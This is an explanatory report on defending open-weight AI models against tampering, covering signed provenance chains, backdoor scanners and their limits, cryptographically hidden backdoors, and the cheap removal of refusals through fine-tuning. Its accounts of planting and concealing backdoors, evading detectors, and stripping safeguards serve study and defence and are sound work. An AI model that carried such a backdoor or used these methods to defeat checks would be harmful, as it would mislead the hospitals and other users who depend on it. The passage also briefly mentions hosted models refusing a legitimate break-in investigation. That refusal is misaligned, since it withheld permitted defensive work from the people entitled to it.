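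Any change to a model file invalidates the original signature, including fine-tuning, merging or compressing the model, or even just converting a pickle file to safetensors. If someone removes a hidden program from a GGUF file, the cleaned copy fails a check against the uploader's signature, even though the infected copy might pass. Whoever makes the new version has to sign it, and the recipient has to decide whether to trust that person too.

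Software makers already list the components of their products in software bills of materials. A similar list for a derived AI model could name the base model, the datasets and the software used in training, with a digest for each. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) argues that existing lists and model cards help report where a model came from, but rarely give evidence of its security that a computer can verify. A signature on the list would identify whoever wrote it, but the list could still leave out a dataset or name the wrong base model.

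When records are missing, software can sometimes infer a model's ancestry from its weights. Help Net Security describes Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that checks whether two language models are related. It first compares their designs and classes the models as related if their specifications are identical. If that comparison is inconclusive, it compares patterns in the weights that tend to survive fine-tuning, such as the geometric relationships between the numbers that represent different pieces of text. The first step could wrongly link models that two groups trained separately from the same design. According to the article, a configuration file gives no evidence of whether someone copied the weights.

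The tool could expose a modified copy that is presented as an original model. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* applies it to Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which are built on Alibaba's Qwen weights and others on weights from Nvidia or Meta. But ancestry is weak evidence about tampering, because a backdoored version of Qwen descends from Qwen, as do many thousands of models without backdoors.

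A chain of signed derivations would give the recipient more to check. Suppose a hospital wants a compressed medical model, and three parties have signed statements about how they made it:

1. The developer states that it released file A.
2. A university states that it fine-tuned A to make B.
3. A volunteer states that they compressed B to make C.

Each statement identifies the files by their digests. The hospital computes the digest of its file and confirms that it matches C. It then checks that the volunteer started from the same B that the university produced, and that the university started from the same A that the developer released. If someone altered B on the way to the volunteer, the second and third statements would list different digests for B. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) has a related goal, which is to keep tamper-proof records of the information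 that accompanies a model.

The chain would also make recalls easier. If researchers found a backdoor in B, anyone whose model's chain included B would know to stop using that model, without relying on Hugging Face's optional labels. The university could add a digest of its training data without publishing any patient records, so that an auditor could later confirm which data it had used.

Each statement would still be only the signer's claim about how one file was made from another. The volunteer could add a backdoor during compression and sign the result. The hospital could check the volunteer's claim by compressing B itself, because the same software and settings will often produce an identical file. The university's claim would be harder to check, because repeating the fine-tuning may give different weights. Attested training would be most useful for fine-tuning, which is one of the few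 jobs it already works for.

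## Testing a downloaded model for hidden behaviour

A complete chain of signatures identifies everyone who made a version of a model, but any of them could have added a backdoor. To look for one, a hospital has to examine the model itself. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, most of which require the weights.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Suppose a trigger occurs in a share p of a hospital's inputs, and the hospital tests a model on n inputs chosen independently. Each input lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one test case contains it is:

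1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the trigger occurs in one input in a million and the hospital tests 10,000 inputs, the chance that at least one contains the trigger is about 1%. The hospital would need to test about three million inputs to raise that chance to 95%. Even then, the testers might mistake a wrong answer caused by the backdoor for an ordinary error.

If the trigger is a mark that the attacker adds later, p is zero in the hospital's past cases, so testing the model on more of them won't reveal the backdoor. An attacker can also make a backdoor depend on two signals at once. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that writes unsafe code only if it detects both an American codebase and a second signal that the developer's own tests would lack, such as a certain company's name. If each signal occurred independently in one input in 1,000, both would occur together in one in a million.

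### Reconstructing a possible trigger

Instead of waiting for the trigger to turn up, a tester can search for an input change that behaves like one. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, does this for image classifiers. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, call it one of the seminal defences. It works roughly as follows:

1. The tester picks one of the model's possible answers, such as "normal", and collects some clean images of other kinds.
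2. A program adds a patch to all the images and adjusts it until the model answers "normal" to nearly all of them, while keeping the patch as small as possible.
3. The program repeats this for every other answer.
4. The tester compares the patches. If one answer needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model may have a backdoor that produces that answer.

In the second step, the program minimises:

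loss on the patched images, with "normal" as the correct answer + λ × size of the patch

This resembles training, except that the program changes the patch instead of the weights. It needs the weights to calculate which changes will help.

In a traffic-sign model with 43 possible answers, a nine-pixel patch stands out if the other 42 patches are around 100 pixels. For a pneumonia model with only two answers, the tester has just two patches to compare, and a difference in their sizes is weak evidence that either is abnormal. The method also relies on the trigger being compact. Reese and colleagues describe test models whose trigger was a colour filter over the whole image, which made detection harder for tools designed to find a small patch. A trigger based on the look of X-rays from one portable machine could cause the same difficulty.

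Text is harder to search because a program can't turn one word gradually into another, as it can with the brightness of a pixel. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 pieces of text. Even at that size, the number of possible three-piece triggers is:

32,000³ ≈ 33 trillion

Some researchers therefore use the model itself to narrow the search. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes training a poisoned model with reinforcement learning to output its own trigger.

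### Examining the weights and internal calculations

Another approach is to train a program to recognise backdoored models from their weights. The tester collects many models, some with known backdoors, and calculates statistics from each one's weights. The program learns which statistics distinguish the backdoored models from the clean ones, and the tester then applies it to the suspect model. This check is quick and doesn't involve running the suspect model, but the collected models have to resemble it. A hospital could perhaps train hundreds of small image networks for such a collection, but not hundreds of large language models.

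Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, proposes a method that needs no such collection. It scores each piece of text in a language model's vocabulary directly from the fine-tuned weights. Part of the real trigger scored highest for all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models. Khilar also tested eight models trained with a penalty meant to hide the trigger. Part of the trigger still ranked first at some point in each network, but not overall. An attacker who knows the method can therefore weaken it, and its success on models with a few hundred million parameters may not extend to much larger ones.

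Testers can also examine activations, the intermediate numbers a network calculates while processing an input. They record activations for two contrasting sets of examples and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises earlier work in which probes detected when experimental models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. Some of those probes worked even though their training examples did not contain the trigger. But a probe can detect this only when the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving one beforehand.

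Finding the trigger from activations is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and assumed the tester already knew the harmful behaviour. Their methods reconstructed the trigger in simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic ones.

### Comparing a copy with a trusted original

If a hospital has the developer's original weights, it can subtract them from those of the suspect copy to see where someone changed the model and by how much. This is most useful when the claimed change is small and predictable. For example, simple rounding to values 0.01 apart should not move any weight by more than 0.005, so a larger change would need an explanation. The differences are harder to interpret after honest fine-tuning or more complicated compression, which also adjusts weights to preserve accuracy.

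The hospital can also run both models on the same inputs and study the cases where their answers differ. This shows how the change affected ordinary answers, but not what the changed model does when the trigger appears.

| Method | Access | Data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | The model's answers | Cases with known correct answers | The trigger is probably absent |
| Trigger reconstruction | Usually the weights | Often some clean inputs | Large or meaning-based triggers are hard to find |
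| Classification from weights | The weights | Usually many similar models, some with known backdoors | It becomes less reliable on large or unfamiliar models |
| Activation probes | The weights, and software to record activations | Contrasting examples | A probe responds only when the trigger appears |
| Comparison of weights | Both sets of weights | None | Honest changes can hide a harmful one |

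Open weights therefore help the defender. According to Zingg and colleagues, users of a closed model can test its answers, repeat published benchmarks, and look for changes in behaviour that suggest the provider has substituted another model. Only the provider, or someone it gives access to, can apply the other four methods in the table. But openness also lets an attacker run published detectors on a backdoored model before uploading it, and keep adjusting the model until the detectors find nothing.

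### What TrojAI found

The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. It began in 2020 with work on detecting hidden behaviour and added work on removing it in 2022. Reese and colleagues wrote its final report, dated January 2026.

TrojAI was organised as a series of competitions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave research teams a set of models to practise on and kept other models secret. Each team submitted its detector as a software package, which NIST ran on the secret models without internet access, so the teams could not inspect those models by hand or adjust their detectors to suit them. NIST also ran the detectors on the practice models to see how much better they did on models the teams had already seen.

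The organisers made 19,264 models for the competitions, about half of them with backdoors:

| Kind of model | Number |
|---|---|
| Language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity, such as recognising malicious files | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 |
| Object detection in images | 918 |
| Large language models | 194 |

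Large language models made up only 1% of the total, and no dataset title mentions medical images. The programme therefore offers much more evidence about small networks than about the language models people now download, and it is only indirectly relevant to radiology.

Classifying a model from its weights was fast and worked best on small models when the detector had similar models for reference. It was much less effective on large, complex networks, where a backdoor's statistical traces were too faint. Reconstructing the trigger took more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Still, Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make the traditional methods obsolete and computationally infeasible, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

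Detectors also transferred poorly between fields. Techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and the teams had to do substantial work to adapt them. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a detector tested on models for photographs will work on a model for CT scans, let alone one that writes reports.

False alarms were a major problem throughout the competition. A detector looks for inputs that reliably produce a wrong answer, but a badly trained model has such inputs even without a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call some of these faults "natural" trojans, using "trojan" to mean a backdoor. For example, a model might learn to associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures of cows also showed grass. The organisers tried to reduce false alarms by making their models as accurate as they could, but the teams still had to filter some out. Models on a public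 hub may be much less accurate than those in the competition, so a detector could raise more false alarms there.

Some of the organisers' backdoors were too easy to find. In one round with large language models, each trigger was a fixed phrase that the models had seen many times during the poisoning, so a poisoned model given the first word would usually complete the phrase. The organisers then developed subtler backdoors, including one that made a model answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product. Detection results depend heavily on how well the people who plant the test backdoors choose to hide them.

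### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Microsoft has turned this tendency to repeat poisoned examples into a detection method. The scanner described by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at the company, doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. It has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. A poisoned model often reproduces examples from the data that poisoned it.
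2. It collects strings of characters that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string largely separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes less likely.
4. It takes the ten strings with the strongest signs and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

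The scanner only has to run the model, which takes less computation than training it. The researchers tested it on 41 models that had learned to repeat a hostile sentence when their input contained a fixed trigger. It detected 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five failures, it either did not isolate the trigger in step two or did not rank it among the ten best strings.

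They also made six models that wrote insecure code in response to a trigger, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. One of these triggers looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Backdoors often respond to inexact triggers, which makes the search easier. In the smallest model, a single piece of the original trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

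The scanner compared favourably with earlier methods. In a test on 12 poisoned copies of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini model, it detected all of them, while a method called ICLScan detected four, even though the researchers had given ICLScan the harmful output.

The results are less general than the number of models suggests. The researchers poisoned 45 of the 47 models themselves, and the 41 models in the main test all had much the same backdoor. The 13 clean models also say little about false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13:

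0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055

Even a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 20,000 false alarms on a hub with two million clean models. The last step also depends on what the tester measures. To detect the insecure code, the researchers used a program that recognises coding flaws. A hospital worried about bad treatment advice would need another way to recognise it.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a different sort of backdoor, whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs the model freely produced, only one was related to the trigger. The test used a single setting and started the output differently, so it did not test the whole scanner. But it suggests that a trigger without fixed wording may rarely appear in what a model repeats.

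Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and has not been tested on models that handle images as well as text. The company advises using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger, which would remove one of the scanner's advantages.

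### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If certain widely held assumptions in cryptography are correct, no improvement in these methods could produce a detector that catches every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this with two constructions. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the company could secretly sell applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval.

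The first construction works with any classifier. The company adds a part that treats some of the input as a message and some as a digital signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the added part changes the model's answer. Without the company's secret key, the bank cannot efficiently find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, even if it has the weights. However, someone who examined the network might notice the signature check, because this construction doesn't hide it.

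The second construction conceals even the existence of the backdoor from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer. The first set of weights consists of random numbers that stay fixed, the network takes the cosine of each result, and training sets only the final weights. The dishonest company chooses the "random" numbers so that adding a secret pattern to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since

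cos(θ + π) = −cos θ

every cosine changes sign, and so does the sum that determines the answer. An approval becomes a refusal, or the reverse.

To detect this, the bank would have to distinguish the doctored numbers from genuinely random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient method of doing so could be used to solve a problem about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no efficient program can solve this problem, and they base some modern encryption on that belief. The proof does not rule out inefficient tests, whose running time grows explosively with the size of the problem and becomes impossibly long.

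The proof rules out a universal detector, but it doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable. The second construction covers networks with one layer of fixed random features, and a similar version covers another simple design under a different assumption. Developers usually train all the layers of a modern network, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the concealed backdoor could survive such training. They also thought backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because existing statistical methods can often find traces of them.

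Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a further reason why poisoned data cannot hide a trigger in this way. If an attacker can train a model to recognise a trigger from 1,000 examples labelled "trigger" or "no trigger", a defender who obtains 1,000 similar labelled examples can repeat the training and get a model that recognises it about as accurately. If the rule that defines the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training can't teach it to the model either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when the rule was designed to be hard to learn.

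The argument depends on the defender having examples of the trigger, which a hospital testing a new download does not have. It is more useful after an attack, when investigators may be able to collect the inputs that caused harm and work out the general rule behind them. Kaneko's proof also does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, as the Microsoft team behind Lazarus did. Such attackers could in principle use cryptography to hide a trigger, though Lazarus was not built that way.

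### Removing a backdoor

If a tester has reconstructed a trigger, the simplest repair is to train the model to ignore it. Another repair is pruning, in which the tester runs the model on clean examples and deletes neurons that stay almost inactive, because these seem to serve only the backdoor. A third method, latent adversarial training, trains the model to behave well even when its activations are disturbed. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a targeted version of this method made backdoor removal more effective in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

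These repairs can make a backdoor less dangerous, but Reese and colleagues say that removing one completely without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem. They expect every repair to reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort 50,000 referral letters a year, and a repair lowers the model's accuracy from 94% to 93%. The model would get 500 more letters wrong each year, with no benefit to the hospital if the model never had a backdoor.

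A repair may also appear to work better than it did. Retesting the model with only the known trigger may miss a remaining backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off a backdoor. A scanner may also reconstruct a working trigger that looks nothing like the attacker's, as Microsoft's did in one case. Training the model against that substitute could disable it but leave the original trigger working.

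Deleting the neurons that respond to a trigger may not stop the behaviour either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when they saw a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly, but suppressing them rarely prevented the switch. Features in the main stream of information between layers sometimes controlled the switch. A tester who removed the features that best detected the trigger could therefore remove the wrong ones.

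Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that someone can rewrite any neural network so that ordinary fine-tuning does not change it. The rewritten network gives the same answers as the original, but the training program calculates an adjustment of zero for every weight. A hospital could notice this easily, because the weights would be identical before and after training, and the model would not have learned anything from the hospital's examples.

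Zingg and colleagues conclude that quick repairs to language models are not robust, and that a lasting repair would probably require retraining the model. If someone altered a public model after its release, the hospital can avoid retraining by deleting its copy and downloading the developer's original. But there may be no clean version if the developer's own training data was poisoned.

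## Removable safeguards and the choice of how to release a model

Much of the policy debate about open weights concerns people who download a model and deliberately alter it so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Signatures and backdoor scanners don't stop them, because they already know what they have changed. A backdoored model harms the people who trust it, but this kind of tampering puts outsiders at risk, such as the victims of a cyberattack that the altered model helped to carry out. To prevent this, a developer can try to make the model harder to alter or limit who gets the weights.

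### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training. Safety training comes later and uses far less data. It teaches the model to refuse certain requests but leaves much of the knowledge needed to answer them in the weights. Someone with the weights can train the model further, and the refusals weaken quickly because the model has little to learn. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Ignorance* that further training could consistently undo earlier protections within several hundred steps or fewer, where a step is one update to the weights.

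Removing a model's safeguards can cost very little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early case in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, for under $200 of computing. A more recent example is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the published version refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did, but refused only 6% of them after Anthropic altered it. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Zhipu, so it benefits from this result, but other researchers have found similar results in older models. Tom's Hardware adds that running the altered model at a useful speed would take an enormous amount of computing power.

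Closed models have weaknesses too. People get round their refusals with carefully worded requests, and *MAIAM* cites a study in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the provider's own fine-tuning service. But the provider can block an account, change the service or run separate programs that check each request and answer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that anyone who holds the weights can run the model without such programs. Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, developed the framework jointly.

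Only one person needs the skill to remove a model's refusals. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team could do it and republish the result for people who lack that skill. Such altered copies are easy to find on Hugging Face, and many of their makers intend them for security testing. Demand for these copies also creates an opening for tampering that targets users. Two of the malicious repositories that Düzgün reported in November 2026 attracted users by offering "uncensored" chat.

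Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets eroded a model's safety training. A hospital that fine-tunes a language model on its own radiology reports should therefore retest the model's refusals afterwards, even if the original model passed.

### Why a developer cannot recall a published model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, explains that nobody can withdraw every copy of a published model. A model-sharing hub can delete its own copy, which puts off many casual users, but a determined person can get the model from someone who kept it. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. By contrast, a company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for all its customers at once.

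The developer also loses the ability to see how people use the model. A licence can forbid certain uses, but according to Tse and colleagues, the restrictions do not reliably carry over when people republish altered versions. Releasing the weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer who withholds them can still release them later.

This permanence helps honest users. Zingg and colleagues count independence among the benefits of open models, and a hospital that has spent months validating a model can keep using that exact version. But a developer that guarantees this cannot also keep the power to recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

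### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

If later safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, or short pieces of text. One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers first removed documents that might teach facts relevant to biological weapons. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

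The filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a prepared list. The stricter version removed all of them, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a second program in the final stage to check what each flagged document was about and put the harmless ones back. The second program took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the biology questions, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

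They then attacked the filtered models by training them on text about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The models resisted substantially, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected only by safety training. Fine-tuning them on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, so a user who adapted such a model would be unlikely to undo the protection by accident.

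The attack was much larger than those in earlier studies but very small compared with the model's original training:

305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.06%

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a large amount in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more for little extra money. The team expected obtaining suitable text to be the greater obstacle. The text they used in their attack came from a project in which other researchers had spent more than $200,000 making datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

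A later study put a price on the computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculated that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the protection in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. They started from the original paper's statement that the attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and assumed that this covered all four runs:

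17 hours × 2 GPUs / 4 runs = 8.5 GPU-hours per run

At $5 per GPU-hour, that costs a little over $40. The original paper reports that its models resisted an attack of 10,000 steps, so completely reversing the protection might take longer, but almost anyone could still afford several times that amount. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how hard it is for an attacker to find the right data.

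Maiwald and colleagues also experimented on protein language models, which learn patterns in the sequences that make up proteins. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In the largest model, filtering out viral proteins made predictions about changes to those proteins noticeably less accurate and hardly affected predictions about other proteins, though one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the removed data, which restored almost all of the lost performance. This extra training cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model and less for the smaller ones. The researchers already had the removed data, so their experiment shows what happens when getting the data is no obstacle. Their result may not apply exactly to models that write text.

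In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model's advantage over the unfiltered one could disappear in short retraining runs of 293 steps. Missing knowledge may therefore not fully explain why the filtered model had resisted tampering. Their runs did not repeat the longest attacks. Maiwald and colleagues still regard strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant protection developed for open weights.

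Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard helped with this, but no combination they tested withstood retraining and supplied text together. Filtering seems to give little lasting protection against behaviour that needs no specialised knowledge, such as abusive language. The study covered one subject and one size of model, and the models were not trained as chatbots or agents. It did not test for backdoors, which an attacker could add to a filtered model as easily as to any other.

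### Options between publishing everything and publishing nothing

No safeguard reliably withstands a determined attempt to remove it, so the developer's main decision is who gets the weights. The table compares six arrangements. The last, training across hospitals, is a way to make a model as well as share one.

| Arrangement | Who gets the weights | What outsiders can examine | Effect on tampering |
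|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, data and code published | Anyone | The model, and the data and code that the developer says produced it | Anyone can alter a copy, but outsiders can search the data for planted examples |
| Weights published without data | Anyone | The model | Anyone can alter a copy, and outsiders can compare it with the original |
| Gated download | People the developer approves | The model, if they are approved | Fewer people can alter a copy, unless somebody leaks one |
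| Staged release | Chosen testers, then larger groups | More at each stage | Testers may find faults early, but protection against alteration ends with publication |
| Hosted access | The provider | The model's answers | Users cannot alter the stored weights, but an insider can |
| Training across hospitals | The hospitals and whoever coordinates them | Whatever the group decides to share | Any participant can send back harmful changes |

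Publishing the data gives outsiders more to inspect, but Zingg and colleagues note that it also exposes the developer to lawsuits, because anyone can search the data for copyrighted or personal material. They add that legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less data. A hospital usually has stronger reasons to keep its data private, because the data consists of patients' scans. For most radiology models, the most a developer could realistically publish is the weights without the data. Zingg and colleagues suggest that published weights and code with private data may suit some uses best, though they do not recommend one level of openness for everyone.

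A gated download works only while everyone who has the file keeps it private. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights where anybody could download them. Even careful approval may not prevent this if enough people have a copy. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 people and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the file, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is:

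1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Thieves could also take weights that a company never meant to share. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they warn that data centres may be unable to keep out the most capable attackers. Releasing weights only to approved recipients is still useful after a leak, because the developer has a list of those recipients and can warn them if it discovers a fault.

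In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, which Z.AI first let vetted security partners test under controlled conditions, then opened more widely. Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Even so, Anthropic's test found that the refusals were easy to remove once the weights were public. The delay can still be useful if defenders spend it fixing the software flaws the model can find. For a radiology model, the early stages could let a few hospitals test it on their own patients before others rely on it.

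Hosted access gives the developer the most control and outsiders the least to examine, and hospitals have to send their scans to the provider.

In federated learning, which AI-LAB offers, a hospital with a quarter of the scans can determine a quarter of each new weight. An intruder at that hospital could tamper with the shared model through that share. The coordinator can look for unusual contributions, but an honest hospital with unusual patients may also stand out. When training ends, the group still has to decide whether to publish the model.

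### What open weights add to existing danger

Some policy analysts judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what exists already:

marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes the weights − risk if it does not

Releasing a model makes little difference if people can already get the same help from a search engine or another model. Tse and colleagues propose matching precautions to how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpassed them would need the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only simplified checks.

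The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos, which Tom's Hardware describes as unreleased, did so in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another test of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while two other leading open-weight models never succeeded. GLM-5.3 gave the public something new compared with those two models, but it may have added little to what a government's own hackers can do.

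Bengio and colleagues raise a further problem, which is that small increases can accumulate. Suppose each of ten releases raises the risk by 2% over the level before it:

1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22

The total risk has grown by 22%, though no single release looked like a serious risk. Each new model also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one, so testing releases one at a time would never reveal the total.

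Their report does not recommend a particular policy. It says open weights let poorer institutions study and adapt models they could not afford to train, and accepts that these benefits may outweigh the risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. For more capable models, it says developers should evaluate the risks before release, including by testing what someone could do after removing the protections. CFG's *Beyond the binary* similarly proposes that the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety and the context of use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and cannot be reversed.

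The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration was less worried in 2024. According to *MAIAM*, it concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to monitor the models and act as they improved. That conclusion is now two years old and concerned much weaker models than GLM-5.3.

Hugging Face argues that defenders need open access to models. The company used GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in after hosted models refused the work. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes co-founder Clement Delangue as writing that "secrecy is not the answer" and that defenders everywhere need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, but the episode is good evidence for his point. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's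 College London, told CNA that restricting defenders while attackers can still use capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage.

Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, argued instead that American companies should keep their safeguards and give more capable tools to users they can verify. OpenAI did something similar after the attack, when it admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. Such a programme would have removed the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen credentials and attack data to an outside company. The intruder ran on OpenAI's models, so a ban on open weights would not have prevented the attack, and it would have made the investigation harder. The case supports keeping some capable open models available to defenders, but it does not show that every new model should be open.

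Zingg and colleagues are more sceptical that openness makes models secure. Open weights help both attackers and defenders find weaknesses, but defenders, unlike users of open-source software, have no cheap and reliable way to repair them. Zingg and colleagues based this judgement on the tools available in 2026 and expect that better ones could change it.

### Different remedies for misuse and for altered copies

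Restricting release is meant to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, while signatures protect honest recipients from altered copies. Anyone could still remove GLM-5.3's refusals if its developer signed it, and a law against publishing models with advanced hacking abilities would not stop a stranger from uploading a backdoored X-ray model under a hospital's name.

Restrictions can even make it harder for honest recipients to detect tampering, because fewer outsiders can examine the model and fewer independent copies exist to compare with a suspect one. Requiring developers to sign their models would have much smaller drawbacks, since everyone could still download, alter and republish them, provided that each new version carried its own maker's signature.

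Tracing models to their source may also help a little against misuse. The Singapore Consensus calls for tools to trace harmful models already in circulation, because prevention alone is not enough once weights are public. Developers can hide an identifying pattern in the weights, or infer from an altered copy which model it came from. Tse and colleagues say people can defeat both methods with some effort, but that the methods make anonymous misuse harder.

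### Which concern applies to a small radiology model

Suppose a university wants to publish the weights of a network that takes in a chest X-ray and gives a probability for each of 14 findings. The network cannot answer questions, so it has no refusals to remove, and retraining it would not yield advice on weapons or hacking, because its training images contained none. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to general-purpose models near the frontier of AI capability, partly to avoid burdening the rest of the open ecosystem, so this network falls far outside its scope.

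A dishonest clinic could still use the weights to find faint changes that make a healthy X-ray look diseased, and then bill an insurer for treatment. Keeping the weights private would make this harder, but the clinic might manage it with another chest X-ray model that is already public. The marginal risk is therefore small, and the benefit of letting other hospitals test and adapt the network could easily outweigh it.

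The danger to honest recipients is much greater, because a hospital could download an altered copy that misses pneumonia. The university can reduce this risk by signing every file in the repository, publishing the digests on its own website and keeping old versions available for comparison. It should also say which machines and patient groups it tested the model on, so that hospitals know what to check for themselves.

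Privacy is the best reason for the university to restrict the download, because a signature would not stop an attacker from using the weights to identify patients in the training set. The university could test for this risk before publication and, if it was too high, give the weights only to hospitals that agreed to protect them.

The answer changes if the university builds a chatbot that drafts radiology reports by fine-tuning a large open-weight language model. The chatbot inherits whatever dangerous knowledge the original had, and fine-tuning may have weakened its refusals. Withholding the chatbot would do little to prevent misuse as long as anyone can download the original and remove its refusals. But hospital staff might reasonably expect a medical chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, so the university would need to retest the chatbot's refusals before signing and publishing it.
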